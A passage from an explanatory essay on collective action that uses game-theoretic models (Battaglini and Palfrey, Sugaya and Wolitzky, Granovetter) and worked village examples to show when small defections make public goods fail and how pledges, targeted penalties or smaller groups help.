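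| Climate | A sum; a treaty can add a threshold | No single threshold | Extreme: China emits a third, most countries under 1% | High for national totals | None in the Paris Agreement; an EU charge on some imports |
| One vote or purchase | A vote has a sharp threshold; purchases trigger orders in batches | Usually unknown beforehand | None for votes, small for purchases | Very low | Usually none |

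Whether small defections add up to failure seems to depend on how many contributors the good needs, whether a penalty falls only on the defector, and how people react when others stop contributing. These factors seem to explain the cases better than small numbers and visible defection, which Hume and Olson thought helped a group. The seven mackerel parties announce their quotas and still overfish, while most American public employees keep paying dues even though they could stop.

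### How many contributors a good needs

The economists Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study a group that gets a good only if at least m of its n members contribute. Success is worth v to each member. Contributing costs each a different amount between 0 and 1, which only that member knows. Since v is less than 1, some members would refuse even if they knew that their contribution was pivotal. If members can't coordinate, each will contribute only if

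cost < v × chance that exactly m − 1 others contribute

Suppose that costs range evenly from 0 to 1, that m is a small share of the group, and that about m people are likely to contribute. The chance that exactly m − 1 others do so is then about 0.4/√m. Members with costs below 0.4v/√m will contribute, and because costs range evenly, this is also the share of the group that contributes. The group can expect 0.4vn/√m contributors, which is enough only if

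0.4vn/√m ≥ m, or m ≤ (0.4vn)^(2/3)

Battaglini and Palfrey prove that the power of two-thirds does not depend on how costs vary. As the group grows, the chance of success approaches certainty if the number of contributors needed grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and zero if it grows faster. n^(2/3) is 100 in a group of a thousand and 10,000 in a group of a million, but the actual limit depends on the benefit and the costs. With v at 0.8, the formula gives about 47 and 4,700. These are the best results such a group can achieve, because nobody contributing is always an equilibrium too.

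This makes Oliver and Marwell's argument about group size more precise. As a group grows, a campaign that needs 20 activists however many people it will help gets easier, but a good that needs a fixed share of the members, however small, eventually becomes impossible. Five per cent of a thousand people is 50, close to the limit of 47, but five per cent of a million is 50,000, more than ten times the limit.

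The result applies to people who contribute only because their contribution might decide the outcome. Stopping measles from spreading requires vaccinating more than nine people in ten, so the model would predict complete failure, but most parents vaccinate partly to protect their own child.

#### Calling for volunteers

Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community that needs three of its ten members to spend an afternoon preparing an event. Each member values the event at 0.5 and their own afternoon at somewhere between 0 and 1. Everyone would agree in advance to draw three names, because even a member who values the afternoon at 1 has only a 30 per cent chance of losing it, an average loss of 0.3, which is less than the event is worth. But once the names are drawn, anyone chosen who values their afternoon at more than 0.5 would rather lose the event than go, so the draw works only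 if someone can make them go.

Instead of compelling people to help, the community can ask for volunteers. If fewer than three come forward, nobody does anything. If more than three do, a draw picks three. Those three will go, because each knows the event will fail if they don't. But a person whose afternoon is worth 0.4 may keep quiet, hoping that three others will volunteer.

| Method | Chance that the event takes place |
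|---|---|
| Each member decides alone | 0% |
| Volunteers, then a draw among them | About 50% |
| A draw among all ten, with compulsion | 100% |

The table again assumes that costs range evenly from 0 to 1. In the second row, Battaglini and Palfrey's equations imply that people volunteer if their cost is below about 0.26. The first row is zero because no group of willing members holds together. If everyone with a cost below 0.125 came, for instance, the chance that exactly two of the other nine would come is 22 per cent, so going would be worth only 0.11. Those with costs just under 0.125 would stay at home, which would make going worth even less to the rest. (Ten friends could simply agree that three particular people will go, but the model counts that as a form of organisation.)

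George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990, as Battaglini and Palfrey describe it, that even the best voluntary scheme, with payments between members, becomes ever less likely to succeed as the group grows. Their result assumed that the total benefit would not cover the total cost if every member had the highest possible cost. Battaglini and Palfrey show that groups can fail even when the benefit would cover that cost, if nobody can make members act. If the community grew to a thousand people and needed 300 volunteers, success would be worth 500 in total and cost at most 300, but the community would practically never find enough volunteers.

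As a group becomes extremely large, a voluntary organisation ends up doing no better than none, but in groups of thousands it can make a great difference. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, a group of 10,000 needs about 500 contributors. The volunteer scheme succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time, while under the same formula an unorganised group with 200 or more members never succeeds. In several laboratory experiments, groups that could talk but not compel anyone came up with similar schemes themselves.

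Organising also takes resources, and Battaglini and Palfrey find that beyond a certain group size the gain no longer justifies them. A group that grows past this size stops organising, and its chance of success drops suddenly. They suggest that this helps explain the contrast between small, effective lobbies and large groups that do nothing.

Members can often watch a campaign grow before they decide whether to join. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models this by letting people join at any time and see how many already have. This helps them coordinate, but it also gives them a reason to wait. When few people join, the others can't tell whether the rest are waiting or unwilling, so they may give up even if enough members are willing. Battaglini and Palfrey find that in very large groups the campaign succeeds almost immediately or never,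 and that the same power of two-thirds separates the two outcomes.

### Collective threats and accidents

A group that needs contributions again and again can threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose that Hume's thousand households have to pay for their drains every year, and agree that if anyone ever defects, nobody will pay again. A household that defects saves 99.70 this year and loses 200 in every later year. If next year counts δ times as much as this year, the year after counts δ², and so on, the threat works if

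200δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 99.70

This is true when δ is at least 0.333, meaning that households value next year at least a third as much as this year. The threshold is this low because one defection ends all cooperation under this rule, so every household is pivotal.

But if each household fails to pay by accident one year in a hundred, the chance of a year with no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Cooperation would almost certainly end in the first year. The village could instead stop cooperating only if more than a certain number of households fail to pay. It would expect about ten accidental failures a year.

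| Failures the village tolerates | Chance that one deliberate defection ends cooperation | Chance that accidents alone end it in a year | How much next year must count, compared with this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 8 | 42% | No amount is enough |
| 15 | 1 in 29 | 4.8% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 in 564 | 0.15% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 16 million | 99.99998% |

If the village tolerates only ten failures, cooperation will last between two and three years on average and be worth about 475 to each household. A one in eight chance of losing 475 does not deter a household from defecting to save 99.70. If the village tolerates 30, accidents will almost never end cooperation, but neither will one more defection. No rule of this kind works unless households value next year about 98 per cent as much as this year.

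A penalty aimed at individuals is far cheaper. The village could check a hundred randomly chosen households a year and impose a fine of 1,000 on any that have not paid. A household that defects has a one in ten chance of being fined, so it loses 100 on average, slightly more than it saves by not paying. A household that means to pay but fails one year in a hundred loses only about 1 a year to fines.

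Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, generalize this comparison. They use channel capacity, a quantity from information theory, to measure how much a group's public information reveals about its members' conduct in each round. If this capacity is C and the group has N members, the information per member is C/N. They prove that cooperation is impossible if C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ, the rate at which members discount the future. Members then behave almost as if there were no later rounds. The result assumes that accidents strike members independently. It describes how the requirements grow with the group but does not give an exact limit for a particular village.

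A single yes-or-no signal, such as whether the meadow flooded, carries at most one bit of information for the whole village. If households have only that signal, a village ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ). A record of each household's payments contains more information in a larger village, so size alone does not prevent cooperation. If the village can't check everyone, checking households at random is nearly the best way to use the information it can collect.

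Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on collective penalties is much more severe. If a group can only reward or punish everyone together, the patience its members need grows almost exponentially with their number. This holds even if everyone can see who failed, because the penalty doesn't use that information. In a large group, one person's defection is unlikely to trigger the penalty unless the threshold is so close to the normal number of accidents that the group regularly punishes everyone.

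Real organisations with many members tend to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is a government-backed cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. It monitors their sales and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them. The cap on Russian mackerel catches is another penalty of this kind.

Targeted penalties work only if somebody is willing to apply them. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a study of schools in western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty. Schools in ethnically mixed areas raised less money, and their committees were less likely to press parents who owed fees or to ask the village chief to visit them. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people find it easier to put pressure on members of their own ethnic group. Monitoring can also fail when the person reported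 can retaliate. On the auction site eBay, sellers used to answer bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own, and in 2008 the company stopped letting sellers rate buyers, probably for this reason.

### A few members who never cooperate

So far we have assumed that every household would pay if it had a good enough reason. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, add players who never cooperate. Players repeatedly meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma without recognising one another. If nobody can predict how many players will never cooperate, cooperation disappears as the group grows, even if everyone else is extremely patient.

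Suppose that each household in the village has a 1 per cent chance of being one that never pays. The others expect about ten such households, but seven or thirteen would not surprise them. An ordinary household can therefore stop paying and be mistaken for one of these. To deter it, the others would have to cooperate noticeably less for each additional defector, but cooperation cannot fall below zero. When the number of defectors could plausibly vary widely, either each additional defector reduces cooperation too little to deter anyone, or cooperation is already low at a typical number of defectors.

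Uncertainty about how many people will never cooperate does more harm than the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly ten households never paid, an eleventh defection would reveal that someone was pretending to be one of them. Smaller groups help because they are less likely to include someone who never cooperates. Sugaya and Wolitzky estimate that if each person has a chance ε of never cooperating, the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or roughly a hundred people when ε is 1 per cent.

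If players can recognise one another, they can punish defectors individually, but each still learns about only one partner at a time. Cooperation becomes possible in much larger groups if players talk before each game and share blacklists of cheaters.

*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that, for public goods, names and records are still not enough if the group can use only voluntary rewards. Suppose that 990 households pay and ten never do. Each of the ten gets a benefit of 297, while the 990 get 197 on average. The 990 can reward one another for paying, but this only moves money among them and leaves their average at 197, so at least some of them would do better by pretending to be one of the ten. The group has to be able to push a defector's payoff below the payers' average, which an involuntary fine can do.

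This narrows Olson's idea of a selective incentive. A reward that the members finance themselves is not enough here, but compulsory union dues can work when workers who refuse to pay lose their jobs. Olson's cheap union insurance falls between the two. Being left out is a penalty if members get a service that is worth more than it costs and that outsiders can't buy elsewhere.

### How defection spreads

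In these models people calculate what they will lose by defecting, but people may also stop contributing simply because others have stopped, as conditional cooperators do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same model can describe a hundred union members who each stop paying dues once a certain number of others have stopped. Granovetter called this number a person's threshold, but "limit" is clearer here because the number applies to one person and is unrelated to the level at which the good is lost.

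Suppose a group's hundred members have limits of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The member with a limit of 0 stops whatever the others do. That defection reaches the second member's limit, their two defections reach the third's, and so on until all hundred have stopped.

If the second member's limit is 2 instead of 1, the first member still stops paying, but nobody now has a limit of 1, so the other 99 go on paying. This change raises the average limit only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw the two unions afterwards might think that one had disloyal members and the other loyal ones, although 99 of the 100 members have the same limit in both.

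Granovetter's riot example with more realistic limits is just as sensitive. In the union version, the average member stops once 25 others have, and members' limits follow a bell curve around that number. About four people stop if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does if it is 13. The jump comes at about 12.2, where the spread is just wide enough for the people with very low limits to set off the rest.

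Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for a complete collapse. In a group of 100, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L members must be willing to stop once L others have stopped. A group can therefore prevent a complete collapse without making everyone loyal. If 60 members would carry on until at least 41 others had stopped, no more than 40 will stop, whatever the other 40 do.

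A gap of one person is much weaker protection than this. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people are slightly unpredictable, so they sometimes act before reaching their limit or fail to act after it. This made the group's outcome more predictable, because small gaps no longer stopped a cascade. In the union, if one member forgot to pay, defections could spread past the missing limit of 1. People in this model can also change back, so a few who resume paying may bring others with them.

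The outcome also depends on whom people watch. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers in his simulations, the crowd with every limit from 0 to 99 usually produced only one rioter, because the chain broke. The crowd with the gap rarely produced more than five or ten. A union whose members see only the colleagues in their own office may therefore lose its members in one office and keep those in the others, much as measles can spread through one community without reaching its neighbours.

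Granovetter did not test the model on data, and limits are hard to observe before people reach them. Most conditional cooperators in the laboratory lower their contributions gradually instead of stopping all at once, so a real collapse is likely to be slower than the one in the model. The payroll figures after *Janus* show no cascade, but Lizzeri found free riding rising five years later, which could be the start of a slow one.

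### Pledges, refunds and smaller groups

People who will contribute only if others do can sign a pledge that binds nobody until enough have signed. This removes the fear of contributing for nothing. They may still be tempted to let others sign instead, depending on how many signatures the pledge requires.

Suppose Hume's village draws up such a pledge for a single payment of 100, and each household has a 1 per cent chance of refusing for its own reasons. The remaining households are self-interested, and each expects the other self-interested households to sign.

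| Signatures required | Chance of getting them | Is signing worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | Yes |
| 992 | 33% | Yes, just |
| 980 | More than 99% | No |

If the pledge requires every household to sign, nobody can free ride, but a single refusal defeats it. If it requires 980 signatures, the village will almost certainly reach that number, so a household can expect to get the drains without signing. The lowest requirement that still makes signing worthwhile is 992, and the village reaches it only a third of the time. Pledges therefore work best among people who are fairly sure the others will sign, or who would sign even at a small expected loss.

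Olson also objected to requiring unanimity because any member can then hold out for most of the gain. The last household to sign could demand almost all of the 199,800 that the other 999 stand to gain.

Unanimity is also hard to reach when the parties merely doubt one another. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models a negotiation in which any party can block a proposal and gain a small private benefit by doing so. When success is worth ten times that benefit, two parties will both let the proposal pass if each thinks the other is at least 10 per cent likely to do so. With seven parties, as in the mackerel fishery, each needs 68 per cent confidence in each of the others, and with 29 it needs 92 per cent. If 29 parties have only 50 per cent confidence in one another, success has to be worth about 270 million times the private benefit. The calculation assumes that the parties can't communicate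 and that they choose independently, so real negotiators should do better.

Refunds work much like pledges. Suppose Bob and Sally each offer money for their radio station, which costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them, and get their money back if the offers total less than 150. If Sally offers 75, Bob does best to offer 75 too, because offering less would lose him the station, which is worth 25 more to him than he would pay. In 1989 the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman proved that a rule of this kind can lead a group to provide a good efficiently. But they assumed everyone knows how much the good is worth to everyone else, which is plausible for two people but hardly possible for a million. Battaglini and Palfrey's volunteer scheme has a built-in refund, since nobody acts unless enough people have volunteered, but it still fails in very large groups.

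Refunds and pledges also need a target. When each contribution adds a little to the public good, as with emissions cuts, there is no natural threshold below which to return the money. A group can still set one by agreeing that nobody will act until a certain number have joined.

Splitting the work into smaller tasks can help more than either. The community that needed three people for an afternoon could ask nine people for a third of an afternoon each. Even the busiest member would then give up only 0.33 for an event worth 0.5. Anyone whose name came up would go without being forced, knowing the event depended on them. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that many tasks don't divide easily, because each extra helper may need training or travel time.

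With some goods, the group can be divided into smaller ones. Suppose the village splits its meadow into a hundred fields, each with its own drains and ten households, and 100 spent on a field still produces benefits of 300 there. A household that pays 100 now gets back 30 instead of 0.30, so defecting saves it 70. The chance that all ten households avoid accidents in a year is about 90 per cent. A threat to end cooperation after any failure would deter defection even if next year counted for only 29 per cent as much as this one. An accident would still end cooperation after about ten years on average, so the households would do better to suspend it for a while than to end it for good. But nobody can split the atmosphere or a migrating fish stock in this way.

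Where the good can't be divided, the group may have to rely on enforcement, which costs money. If checking whether a household has paid costs 50, a hundred checks a year cost 5,000, or 5 for each household in the village, out of a gain of nearly 200. If each check cost 2,000, enforcement would use up the entire gain. The village could save money by checking only ten households and raising the fine to 10,000. Honest households would lose no more on average, but one that forgot a single payment could lose fifty years of benefits and might be unable to pay. Inspection, like punishment in the laboratory, is also a public good. The village can add the 5 to every bill and fine anyone who refuses to pay, but its members must first agree to give somebody the power to fine them.
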